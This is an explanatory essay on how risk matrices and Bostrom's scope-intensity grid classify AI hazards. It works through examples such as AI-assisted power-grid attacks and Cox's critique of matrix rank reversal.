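# Risk matrices for AI hazards, and Bostrom's grid of scope and intensity

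## Two grids for sorting risks

A risk matrix is a table that sorts possible harms by how likely they are and how bad they would be. Engineers, companies and governments use such tables to decide which dangers to deal with first. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) used a different table, which sorts risks by how many people they threaten and how badly each of those people would fare. He calls the worst category existential risks, meaning those that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically cut down its potential. Both tables appear in discussions of artificial intelligence, and they are easy to confuse because they look alike.

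People sort AI hazards because they cannot deal with all of them at once, and because the harms vary widely in size. They range from a swindler using a cloned voice to talk one person out of their savings to human extinction. Bostrom lists a superintelligent machine with badly chosen goals as one route to extinction. In his example, someone asks the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Few people would want to spend the same effort on fraud and extinction, or assign both to the same office.

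Money and staff are limited even for the hazards in between. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that many operators of these systems are short of both, and that upgrading their equipment can itself interrupt service. Legislators have a similar problem in deciding how strictly to regulate. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, puts stricter requirements on riskier uses. According to *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the vast majority of uses, such as spam filters and computer games, carry no particular risk and face minimal rules or none. Britain keeps a national register of 95 risks. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials score them on standard scales so that planners can compare, for example, a flood with a cyberattack.

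### Hazard, risk, likelihood and severity

One example illustrates all the basic terms. Attackers use an AI model to help them break into a power grid's control systems and cut off the electricity.

Parts of this have already happened. In December 2025 attackers tried to disrupt Poland's energy system by targeting distributed energy resources, such as small generators spread around the network. Britain's grid operator, NESO, cites the attack as a warning. In August 2026 American agencies described a campaign against Siemens industrial controllers, devices that energy and water companies use to run pumps and monitor processes. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reported that the attackers had AI-generated scripts but were still scouting targets and building tools. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government*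 (2026) says that AI-enabled campaigns have targeted several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October 2026. "Super intelligence" in that title just means AI, not the superintelligent machine in Bostrom's scenario. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) traces the phrase to an executive order.

A *hazard* is a "potential source of harm", according to ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide for people who draft safety standards. The guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. In the example, the hazard is an AI model that can help plan the attack.

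A hazard can exist for years without hurting anyone, so a measurement of the hazard alone is a poor guide to how much harm to expect. The security company Frenos tested ten AI models on planning attacks against industrial systems, and three of them produced a working plan in roughly 90% of attempts, Sabin reports. That figure is alarming, but the chance of a blackout is far lower, because someone would also have to want one, pick a target, carry out the plan and get past the people defending the grid. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a model's capabilities are a source of risk, and a capability score is an input to a risk estimate. Many published AI "risk" results give only the capability score.

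The term *risk* also covers the harm itself. Guide 51 defines it as a "combination" of the probability that harm will occur and the severity of that harm. The AI Act puts the same definition into law in point 2 of the European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, adding only a "the" and an "an" to the guide's wording.

Neither text specifies a formula for the "combination" of the two quantities. Multiplying them, looking them up in a table, and describing them side by side all fit the definition.

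Standards also differ on the definition of risk. ISO 31000, which covers risk management in organisations, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be positive. Touzet and colleagues prefer Guide 51 for advanced AI. They argue that ISO 31000 is mostly about an organisation's own aims, whereas the harms from advanced AI can fall on society at large. That seems right for the grid attack, where most of the people who lost power would have no connection to the AI developer.

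*Likelihood* is the probability of the harmful outcome over a stated period. Guide 51 splits this probability into parts: whether people or property are exposed to the hazard, whether a harmful event then occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the damage. Here is how that might go for the grid, with invented numbers. Say there is a 50% chance that, within two years, a capable group turns such a model on the national grid. If it does, there is a 20% chance that it gets into the control systems. Once it is in, there is a 20% chance that the operators fail to contain it. Multiplying the three gives

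0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02,

or a 2% likelihood of a national blackout within two years.

A probability of 2% means very little without the period it covers. If the chance of a blackout were 2% in each of five successive two-year periods, and the periods were independent, the chance of at least one blackout in ten years would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10%. The UK government assesses malicious risks such as cyberattacks over two years and other risks over five, reasoning that malicious threats change faster.

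*Severity* is how bad the outcome would be if it happened. The Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack*, an entry from an earlier edition of the British government's risk register, describes a national blackout in winter. Everyone without a backup generator loses mains power at once. The blackout also disrupts phone networks, water, sewage and fuel supplies, and some people die. Engineers reconnect small pockets of customers within hours and a "skeletal network" within a few days. Full restoration could take up to a week, though bad damage could delay some critical services for months.

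*Expected loss* is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. If the blackout would cost £10 billion (again an invented figure), a 2% likelihood gives an expected loss of £200 million. The engineering reference chapter *Definitions and Terminology* traces the idea to a paper that Abraham de Moivre published with the Royal Society in 1711. Expected loss is the most exact way to combine the two halves of risk, but it needs a number for each. It also treats very different situations as equal. A wave of small AI-assisted frauds that was certain to cost £200 million would have the same expected loss as the blackout, although only the blackout would require emergency generators.

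### Reading a likelihood-severity matrix

People use a risk matrix when they lack exact numbers or want to see many risks at a glance. It replaces the probability with a few bands of likelihood and the loss with a few bands of severity. Here is a small one for AI-assisted attacks on a power grid. Its bands and ratings are made up, but the designer of any matrix has to choose them.

| Likelihood within two years | Minor: a town loses power for an hour | Serious: a region loses power for a day | Catastrophic: a country loses power for days |
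|---|---|---|---|
| High (above 10%) | Medium | High | High |
| Medium (1% to 10%) | Low | Medium | High |
| Low (below 1%) | Low | Low | Medium |

The national blackout, at 2%, goes in the middle row and the right-hand column, where the rating is "high". This placement means that an AI-assisted attack that cuts off power to the whole country for days has a 1% to 10% chance of happening within two years, and that users of the matrix should attend to it before anything rated medium or low.

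The same hazard could also belong in other cells. An attack that the operators mostly contain might black out one town for an hour, which is more likely and less severe. So whoever fills in the matrix has to choose which outcome to rate. The British register uses a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of each risk after leaving out highly unlikely extremes.

The matrix in the UK's National Risk Register has five bands on each side. The 2026 register gives a cyberattack on water infrastructure a likelihood of 5% to 25%, which it labels "highly unlikely", and a "moderate" impact. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, "moderate" here means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost reaching hundreds of millions of pounds. A reader who saw only the labels would probably expect less harm and might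 expect a lower likelihood.

The ratings in a matrix form an *ordinal scale*, which gives an order but no distances. "High" is above "medium", but the scale doesn't specify by how much. This is also true when the bands are numbered. On the British scale, a likelihood score of 2 means 0.2% to 1%, and a score of 4 means 5% to 25%, so the score is twice as large but the probabilities are 25 times as large. Arithmetic that treats the scores as quantities will therefore give wrong results.

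### Bostrom's grid and the missing axis

Bostrom's grid has six cells, formed by three levels of scope and two of intensity. *Scope* is the size of the group at risk, which can be personal, local or global. *Intensity* is how badly each member of the group would suffer. An "endurable" harm is one people can recover from or find ways to cope with, while a "terminal" one kills them or irreversibly cripples their prospects. Bostrom's personal examples are a stolen car (endurable) and a fatal car crash (terminal). His local examples are a recession in one country and a genocide. Globally, the thinning of the ozone layer is endurable, and the terminal cell contains only an X, which stands for existential risk.

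Bostrom's grid splits what the matrix calls severity into two axes, scope and intensity. A national blackout counts as catastrophic in the matrix partly because it affects so many people, which is scope, and partly because of what it does to each of them, which is intensity. Probability has its own axis in the matrix, but in Bostrom's grid both axes are taken, so it becomes a third dimension that can be superimposed.

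A matrix is therefore useful for ranking risks for action, while Bostrom's grid classifies them by the kind of outcome at stake. One can fill in the grid without estimating likelihood, beyond judging that the outcome is possible.

A national blackout shows how the matrix and Bostrom's grid differ. In Bostrom's sense, the blackout is local because it strikes one country, and endurable because power returns. (For a patient who dies when a ventilator stops, it is a personal terminal harm. Bostrom makes the same allowance for wars, which persecuted groups may not survive even if humanity does.) If a new AI model raises the likelihood of the blackout from 0.5% to 2%, its rating in the matrix goes from medium to high, and a sensible operator would spend more on defence. Its place in Bostrom's grid would stay the same even if the likelihood rose to 50%.

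By contrast, two people can agree that the superintelligent machine belongs in the X cell even if one thinks it has a one in five chance of destroying humanity and the other thinks the chance is one in a million. They will disagree about what to do, and the grid cannot settle that. The matrix doesn't handle the case well either. Unless the designer added a further band, extinction would have to go in the right-hand column with a week-long blackout.

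A risk can therefore be existential without being urgent. Nor does "endurable" mean "acceptable". Bostrom counts a Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade as an endurable global risk because humanity could eventually recover, but he also calls it extremely horrible. To judge how serious a risk is, Bostrom brings back probability and also considers how much we can change it. Other things equal, a risk is more serious if our actions can make its probability much larger or smaller. Neither table has an axis for this effect of our actions.

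Reversibility also matters in European law. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A power grid failure that was fully repaired within a week would not obviously qualify, though any deaths it caused would count under a separate heading. But the Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, as a matrix does, and leaves open whether severity should give special weight to irreversible losses.

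Bostrom's classification uses probability only to require that a risk have some chance of happening, as far as anyone can tell at the time. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. We now know this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk at the time, because the people deciding whether to go ahead had to act on what they knew, and they gave the disaster some probability. That small probability was enough to put the test in the worst cell of Bostrom's grid, whereas the matrix above would put it in the bottom row and rate it "medium".

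## How a likelihood-severity matrix is built

Most of the judgements in a risk matrix are made before anyone rates a hazard. Someone has to choose which outcome to rate, where each likelihood and severity band begins, and which rating each cell gets. Changing any of these choices can change a hazard's rating even if the evidence stays the same.

This section uses two government matrices as examples, one from the US Department of Defense and one from Britain's National Risk Register. The American matrix comes from *MIL-STD-882E*, the military's 2012 standard for system safety, which covers equipment, infrastructure and software. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists a September 2023 revision as the current version. For AI, Khlaaf (2023) adapted the American standard in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, and Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues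 (2025) built a much larger matrix of their own in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*.

### Stating the outcome and the period

An assessor starts with a hazard, such as an AI model that can help attack a power grid, and turns it into a statement that will prove true or false. One example is "an AI-assisted attack cuts off power to all of Britain for at least a day within the next two years".

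British officials write a reasonable worst case for every risk so that they don't compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another, according to official guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024).

The choice of outcome can change the rating a great deal. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, pointed out that the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) gave cyberattacks on infrastructure a "moderate" impact as a group, but gave the failure of the national electricity transmission system a "catastrophic" one. A cyberattack could cause that failure. According to the register, officials group some sensitive risks and plot each group at the average of its members' scores. This partly explains the difference, because an attack that blacked out the country would be averaged with much milder ones.

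General-purpose AI models make this step harder because people can use them for almost anything. Khlaaf recommends starting from an *operational design domain*, a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a system should work properly. The assessor picks one application, such as medicine, and then goes through the users, the routes into the system and the groups of people it might disadvantage. Aviation regulators similarly certify a particular aircraft design rather than aircraft in general. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a skin cancer classifier whose training data under-represents some groups is used on non-white skin and misses a cancer or calls it benign. The drawback of this approach is the extra work of assessing each intended use of a model separately.

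Some worries about AI are never written as a statement of this kind. The UK government treats the "evolving impact" of AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge rather than a single event, and assesses it by a separate method. The 2026 register covers AI mainly through its effect on events such as cyberattacks, which it makes faster and easier to launch.

A likelihood estimate also needs a time period. British officials estimate the chance that the event happens at least once in two or five years. MIL-STD-882E measures likelihood over the life of an item, which suits a helicopter better than an AI model that its developer may replace within months.

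### Setting the severity bands

Next, the designer lists the kinds of harm that count and divides them into severity categories. MIL-STD-882E has four: catastrophic (1), critical (2), marginal (3) and negligible (4). In Khlaaf's version for AI, the catastrophic category includes death, permanent total disability, significant loss of assets and irreversible environmental damage. The critical category includes incitement, manipulation, radicalisation or discrimination that may lead to mental or physical harm. The lower categories cover injuries and errors that affect a few people or do no lasting damage.

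Khlaaf's matrix puts one death and a million deaths in the same top severity category. That is reasonable for an engineer working on one vehicle, but it is a poor fit for AI, which could kill anywhere from one person to everyone.

The British register sets numerical thresholds for several kinds of harm. The thresholds below are from its 2023 edition, and the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) repeats them.

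| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Any table like this implies an exchange rate between lives and money. At the bottom of the British scale, one death gets the same score as a loss of £1 million. At the top, roughly 1,000 deaths get the same score as a loss of £10 billion, or £10 million per death. The rate changes because the bands for deaths grow about fivefold at each step, while the bands for money grow tenfold. I doubt anyone intended the rate to be ten times higher for large disasters than for small ones.

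British officials score a disaster's severity from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions: human welfare, behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. The 2023 register says that officials combine these scores into one, but it gives no formula. The guide to the 2026 register describes the overall score as driven by the most severe consequences. The choice of formula can change the result. A disaster that scored 5 for the environment and 0 for everything else would get a 5 overall if officials took the highest score, but less than 1 if they took a simple average.

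### Setting the likelihood bands

The designer can describe likelihood in words, numbers or both. The five ordinary levels in MIL-STD-882E are frequent (A), probable (B), occasional (C), remote (D) and improbable (E). According to Hardware AI Review's *What Is MIL-STD-882E?*, the standard defines "remote" as "unlikely but possible to occur during the life of the item".

Words let people rate a hazard when they have no data, but readers attach very different numbers to them. Even one government can give the same range of probabilities different labels. On the yardstick that British intelligence analysts use, a chance of 5% to 25% is "highly unlikely", but the guide to the 2026 register labels that range "High" when it discusses a future pandemic. Both labels make sense in context, since a 20% chance is low in a weather forecast but alarming to a health ministry if the hazard is a pandemic.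 The register's top likelihood band starts at 25%, so it covers everything from "unlikely" to "almost certain" on that yardstick.

Numerical bands can be arbitrary too. According to slides from a 2005 talk published by NDIA, an American defence industry association, the "remote" band in an earlier edition of the military standard ran from one in a million to one in a thousand. It covered a thousandfold range because the committee had too few levels to drop by a factor of ten at each one. The one-in-a-million threshold came from munitions, where it had "seemed" unapproachable. Khlaaf's "occasional" band covers a hundredfold range, from one in a thousand to one in ten.

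I would still take the arbitrary numbers over the words, because if a number turns out to be wrong, other people can see by how much. Each British band is also about five times as likely as the one below, so moving up a band means roughly the same thing anywhere on the scale.

A numerical band also needs a unit. In the older military standard, the numbers applied to a single item, not the whole fleet. For AI, the choice of unit can make a large difference. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of two million, the hazard is "improbable" for a single conversation. With 100 million conversations a day, it will happen about 50 times a day.

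### Rating the cells

The designer now has an empty grid and must decide how much attention each cell deserves. The military's answer, as conference slides from NDIA reproduce it, looks like this:

| Severity | Frequent (A) | Probable (B) | Occasional (C) | Remote (D) | Improbable (E) | Eliminated (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | High | High | High | Serious | Medium | Eliminated |
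| Critical (2) | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
| Marginal (3) | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
| Negligible (4) | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Eliminated |

Each hazard gets a code made of its severity number and likelihood letter. A hazard coded 3D has marginal severity and remote likelihood, so its risk is medium.

Organizations choose these ratings rather than deriving them from a calculation. The U.S. Air Force's Arnold Engineering Development Complex, for example, rates all of the general standard's medium cells as low. That raises the number of low cells from 3 to 11 out of 20, excluding the "eliminated" column. An improbable accident that could kill someone is a medium risk under the general standard but a low risk at Arnold, where a squadron commander or director can approve it.

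Khlaaf's matrix for AI gives the codes from 1A to 4E but no ratings. A company that adopted it would have to decide for itself whether, say, 2C was acceptable. Khlaaf explains that this is difficult because machine learning models fail in new and unpredictable ways, so engineers cannot measure their failure rates as they would for a control system.

### Placing the hazard and recording the reasons

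To place an attack in their matrix, British officials weigh the attackers' intent and capability against the target's vulnerability, and express the result as a percentage. (Where such percentages can come from when nothing similar has happened before is a problem for a later section.)

Khlaaf rates the skin cancer classifier 2B (critical and probable), which would be high in the military matrix. A language model whose biased output harms some groups more than others gets 2C (critical and occasional), which would be serious. These ratings are illustrative, and the likelihood letters are not based on measurements, because estimating likelihood is outside the paper's scope.

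An uncertain risk can span several cells. The 2026 British register puts the likelihood of a digital outage anywhere from 1% to over 25%, and its impact anywhere from moderate to catastrophic, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That range covers 9 of the 25 cells. Officials plot each risk as a dot with lines extending from it to show the uncertainty, which the dot alone would hide. They also add a confidence rating, which reflects the quality of the evidence, the assumptions and outside events that could change the assessment.

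The assessor should then write down the reasons so that other people can check them. Wisakanto and colleagues require a log of the steps leading to harm, the assumptions, the quality of the evidence, and how much the estimate would change if an assumption proved wrong. The blackout example shows why the last item is useful. If the chance that operators fail to contain the attack were 0.6 instead of 0.2, the likelihood would rise from 2% to 6%. The blackout would stay in the 1% to 10% band and keep its rating, so there would be little point in arguing over that number.

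### Rating again after mitigation

Khlaaf's template has one column for the rating before any safety measures, one for the measures and one for the rating afterwards. The skin cancer entry stops at 2B. If the developer added many more images of darker skin, and tests showed that the likelihood of a missed cancer had fallen to remote, the code would change to 2D and the military rating would fall from high to medium. The severity would stay at 2, because a missed cancer would be as bad as before. Other measures reduce severity. For example, backup generators in hospitals reduce the number of deaths in a blackout without making one less likely.

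Khlaaf recommends repeating the process until no undesirable risk remains. The military standard *MIL-STD-882E* (Gill, 2012) also includes a formal step for accepting the remaining risk. This is the seventh of its eight elements and comes after engineers have verified that their measures work. Under a 2007 Department of Defense policy, someone must accept the risk before people or equipment are exposed to it. For AI, the equivalent would be a decision to accept the risk before testers or customers get access to a model.

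The 2012 standard added the "eliminated" level for hazards that engineers have removed completely. I think an AI developer could seldom justify using it for a model's behaviour because, as Khlaaf points out, the design of a machine learning model determines how it learns, not what it learns. Eliminating a connection is easier. A model with no access of any kind to a pump's controls cannot send the pump a bad command, whatever it has learned.

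Ratings go out of date when the system changes. The Air Force complex reassesses risks whenever someone modifies a system and reviews low risks at least every three years. For AI, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest reassessing after a major model update, the discovery of a new exploit or a sudden increase in a warning sign such as the model's ability to deceive.

### A full matrix for AI

Wisakanto and colleagues, from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, adapted methods that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to study rare accidents. Their matrix is part of a spreadsheet, which was in early user testing when they described it. Assessors go through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, its connections to the outside world and the parts of society it could harm. For each, they write out chains of events. In one example from the paper, a system uses advanced reasoning to exploit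 a security flaw, which disrupts critical infrastructure. The assessors consider harm both from a system that does something dangerous very well and from one that makes mistakes.

They then choose one of six harm severity levels, HSL-1 to HSL-6. These are the main thresholds as published, including some figures that look like misprints:

| Level | Deaths | Damage | People out of work for a year or more | Social disruption |
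|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSL-1: marginal but non-trivial | 1+ | $10 million+ | 300+ | Large, costly protests |
| HSL-2: tragic | 20+ | $200 million+ | 6,000+ | Riots in several cities |
| HSL-3: severe | 700+ | $7 billion+ | 200,000+ | Widespread rioting or martial law |
| HSL-4: devastating | 40,000+ | $40 billion+ | 12 million+ | Severe destabilisation of several states |
| HSL-5: extreme | 3.5 million+ | $35 trillion+ | 15,000+ | Breakdown of order in dozens of countries |
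| HSL-6: globally catastrophic | 500 million+ | $400 trillion+ | Most people cannot earn a living | Collapse of civilisation |

The death thresholds come from the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The first threshold is 21, and each later one is the previous threshold multiplied by the next number in the sequence, so the second is 21 × 34 = 714 and the third is 714 × 55 = 39,270. Rounding gives 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million. The bands therefore get wider as they go up, from a 35-fold range of deaths in HSL-2 to a range of more than 140-fold in HSL-5.

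Wisakanto and colleagues chose this accelerating pattern to reflect how harm from AI can cascade through society, and they chose the starting point to give practical thresholds. A different sequence could have served the same purposes. The formula would put the upper limit of HSL-6 at about 117 billion deaths, more than ten times the number of people alive, so in practice the top band has no upper limit. It includes both the loss of 500 million people and human extinction.

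For likelihood, assessors choose a level from LL-8 down to LL-0 for the period of the assessment, for example one year or five. Each level from LL-8 to LL-1 covers a tenfold range. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer these broad bands because an exact probability for an unprecedented event would give a false impression of precision. The two levels together give a rating from 0 to 9:

| Likelihood | HSL-1 | HSL-2 | HSL-3 | HSL-4 | HSL-5 | HSL-6 |
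|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL-8: 1 in 10 to 1 in 1 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| LL-7: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| LL-6: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| LL-5: 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| LL-4: 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| LL-3: 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| LL-2: 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
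| LL-1: 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| LL-0: 1 in 1 trillion or less | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Placing two hazards

The national blackout had a 2% likelihood (1 in 50) within two years, which is LL-7. Its invented cost of £10 billion is more than $7 billion and well below $40 billion, so it belongs in HSL-3. Together, these levels give a rating of 6.

Bostrom's superintelligent machine, which kills everyone, goes in HSL-6. Someone who puts the chance of this at one in five during the assessment period would choose LL-8 and get a 9. Someone who puts it at one in a million is on the border between LL-3 and LL-2, and would get a 7 or a 6. If a team of assessors still disagrees after comparing reasons, the framework uses the highest well-justified estimate, which here is the 9.

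A 6 for the machine would tie with the blackout, which is defensible because their expected losses are similar. If the machine's chance is 1 in 50 million, which also gives a 6, multiplying it by eight billion deaths gives an expected loss of 160 deaths. The blackout's expected loss is 2% of roughly $13 billion, or $260 million. This equals 26 deaths at $10 million per death, the rate implied by the first row of the severity table. The two losses are within a factor of ten, which is close for such wide bands. Other pairs of cells do worse, as the next section explains.

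The summary of a full assessment shows the highest rating for each group of system features and the highest rating overall. Wisakanto and colleagues use the maximum so that averaging does not hide a serious risk. As a result, examining more scenarios can raise the ratings but not lower them, and a developer who examined 500 scenarios may get a worse overall rating than a careless rival who examined 20. Each summary includes a code for the depth of the assessment, which anyone comparing two AI systems should check first.

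### What one severity scale assumes

Wisakanto and colleagues started from deaths and then looked for equally serious amounts of other harms. In most rows of the severity table, one death equals $10 million of damage or about 300 people out of work for a year or more. Assessors need some way to compare such different harms, but this rate is an ethical judgement that many people would reject. It assumes that enough lost money is always as bad as a lost life, and that it makes no difference whether the money belonged to a bank or to pensioners. Social disruption has no unit, so the decision to place riots in several cities beside 20 deaths rests on judgement alone.

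Three entries do not fit the rate of $10 million per death. The damage threshold for HSL-4 should be $400 billion, not $40 billion. The paper's example of harm at that level is a $500 billion loss, so the published figure is probably missing a zero. HSL-6 should start at $5 quadrillion, but the published $400 trillion may be deliberate, since the world may not contain $5 quadrillion of property.

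The unemployment figure for HSL-5 is the most misleading. The table gives 15,000 people, but it should be about a billion. An assessor who took the figure literally could put the loss of 20,000 jobs at HSL-5, the level for which the paper lists the Second World War as an example. If the job losses were likely, they would be rated 9. The correct level is HSL-2, which would give them a rating of 5.

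Harms of different kinds can also add up. An AI failure might kill 15 people, destroy $150 million of property and put 5,000 people out of work for a year. Each harm alone would be in HSL-1, but at the table's rates they are together equivalent to 15 + 15 + 17 = 47 deaths, which is HSL-2. Assessors estimate each kind of harm separately before choosing a level, so an assessor who used only the most severe one would rate this failure too low.

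### The missing likelihood levels

The likelihood table includes everyday comparisons to help assessors choose a level, but several are in the wrong place. The chance of getting heads seven times in a row is 1 in 128, which belongs in LL-6, but the table puts it in LL-7. The table also swaps two poker hands, listing four of a kind (about 1 in 4,200) as rarer than a straight flush (about 1 in 72,000). Anyone who calibrates their estimates with these examples could be off by one level.

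The bottom of the scale has a bigger problem. LL-1 ends at 1 in 100 million and LL-0 begins at 1 in a trillion, so probabilities in the 10,000-fold range between them have no level. This hardly matters for minor harms, because LL-1 already gives them a rating of 0. For HSL-6, however, the rating drops from 6 at LL-1 to 0 at LL-0. A one-in-a-billion chance of human extinction, with an expected loss of eight lives, could therefore be rated 6 or 0, depending on which way the assessor rounded.

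Assessors could plausibly assign a probability in this gap, because the framework allows extremely low probabilities when tests show that a model lacks an ability it would need to cause the harm. A developer with such evidence would have an obvious reason to round down to 0. Four more tenfold levels would close the gap. In the HSL-6 column, the rating falls by one every two levels, so continuing the pattern would give the missing cells ratings of 5, 5, 4 and 4.

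## Why matrix ratings can put risks in the wrong order

The risk analyst Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a risk matrix can fail to give the bigger risk the higher rating. Cox compared matrix ratings with expected losses and found two main faults. A matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different size, which is called *range compression*. It can also give the higher rating to the risk with the smaller expected loss, which is called *rank reversal*.

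Both faults come from dividing two continuous scales into boxes, so they would remain even if assessors knew every probability and loss exactly.

### How many pairs a small matrix can rank

The simplest case is a matrix with two rows and two columns. Put probability and consequence (Cox's word for severity) on scales from 0 to 1, and cut each scale at 0.5. A risk in the upper half of both scales rates high, a risk in the lower half of both rates low, and the two mixed cells rate medium. These are the expected losses that each rating can cover:

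| Rating | Number of cells | Smallest expected loss | Largest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Medium | 2 | 0 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Low | 1 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

The medium range overlaps with the low and high ranges, so a medium risk could be smaller than a low one or bigger than a high one. We can tell from the ratings which of two risks is bigger only if one is rated high and the other low.

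If two risks are chosen at random, with all values equally likely and probability independent of consequence, each has a 1 in 4 chance of landing in any given cell. The chance that risk A is high and risk B is low is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, and the chance of the opposite is also 1/16. These add up to 1/8, so the matrix can rank only one pair in eight with certainty. Cox gives less than 10% as an example of the share for typical matrices.

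Requiring certainty makes the matrix look worse than it is. In three pairs out of eight, both risks get the same rating and the user can only guess. In the remaining half, one risk is medium and the other is low or high, and the ratings are usually right. The medium risk is actually smaller in about 17% of medium-low pairs (a quarter of the natural logarithm of 2), and actually bigger in about 2% of medium-high pairs. Someone who followed the matrix and tossed a coin for the ties would put about 76% of all pairs in the right order.

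### When severe risks are also rare

The 76% figure holds only if probability and consequence are unrelated. In practice, severe outcomes tend to be rarer than mild ones. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu point out in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (2015) that risk management helps to cause this, because people work hardest to prevent the worst outcomes. So far the pattern also holds for AI, since chatbots often make small mistakes but no AI system has killed a million people.

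Suppose every risk lies on the line

probability = 0.75 − consequence,

so that worse outcomes are always less likely. Here are six risks from that line, rated with the same small matrix:

| Consequence | Probability | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | Medium | 0.110 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.090 |
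| 0.70 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |

Both low risks have a larger expected loss than any of the four medium ones. The same is true of every low and medium risk on the line. If the consequence is c, the expected loss is c × (0.75 − c), which equals 0.140625 − (c − 0.375)². It is largest at c = 0.375 and shrinks as c moves away in either direction, falling to 0.125 at c = 0.25 and c = 0.5. The low risks lie between those two points, so their expected loss is at least 0.125, while the medium risks lie outside them and have a smaller one.

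The matrix therefore puts two of these risks in the wrong order whenever it rates them differently. A coin toss would order them correctly half the time, which is why Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases.

No real set of risks lies so neatly on a line, and the misordering depends on how probability and consequence are related. If probability equaled consequence, so that likelier risks were also more severe, every risk would be rated high or low and the matrix would never put two of them in the wrong order.

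Vatanpour and colleagues looked for the problem in Canadian data from 1987 to 1996 on 12 infections that patients can catch from donated blood. The more severe infections were rarer, with a correlation of −0.81, but the matrix made no clear mistake. Epstein-Barr virus was rated medium and had a larger calculated risk than any infection rated low. The matrix did show range compression, since its low category covered a thousandfold range of risk.

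Vatanpour and colleagues found a rank reversal only after adding four hypothetical infections that fitted the pattern in the data. Two of these rated medium with calculated risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while the real TT virus rated low with an estimated risk of 10. They conclude that the practical problem was limited and that nobody should abandon matrices entirely. Their result is reassuring about blood banks, but it rests on a dozen infections, none rated high, so much of the matrix remained untested.

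### Cox's rules for colouring a matrix

Cox also asked how a designer could prevent the worst mistakes. The Eight to Late blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* goes through the argument, which uses red for the top rating, green for the bottom one and other colours in between.

Cox's minimum requirement is *weak consistency*, which means that every risk in a red cell must have a larger expected loss than every risk in a green cell. In a matrix that meets this requirement, a red cell can never share an edge with a green cell.

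To prove this, suppose that a green cell lies immediately to the left of a red one. Along their shared edge, the consequence is c, while the probability rises from p₁ at the bottom to p₂ at the top. A risk just inside the green cell, near the top of the edge, has an expected loss close to c × p₂. A risk just inside the red cell, near the bottom, has a smaller expected loss, close to c × p₁. The red cell therefore contains a smaller risk than one in the green cell, which breaks weak consistency. If the cells lie one above the other, the same argument works with probability and consequence swapped.

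For example, a green cell and a red cell might share an edge at a consequence of 0.5, running from a probability of 0.5 to 1. A green risk with consequence 0.49 and probability 0.95 then has an expected loss of about 0.47, while a red risk with consequence 0.51 and probability 0.55 has an expected loss of about 0.28.

The underlying problem is that the cells are rectangular. On a graph of probability against consequence, all risks with the same expected loss lie on a downward-sloping curve, which always cuts through cells instead of following their horizontal and vertical sides.

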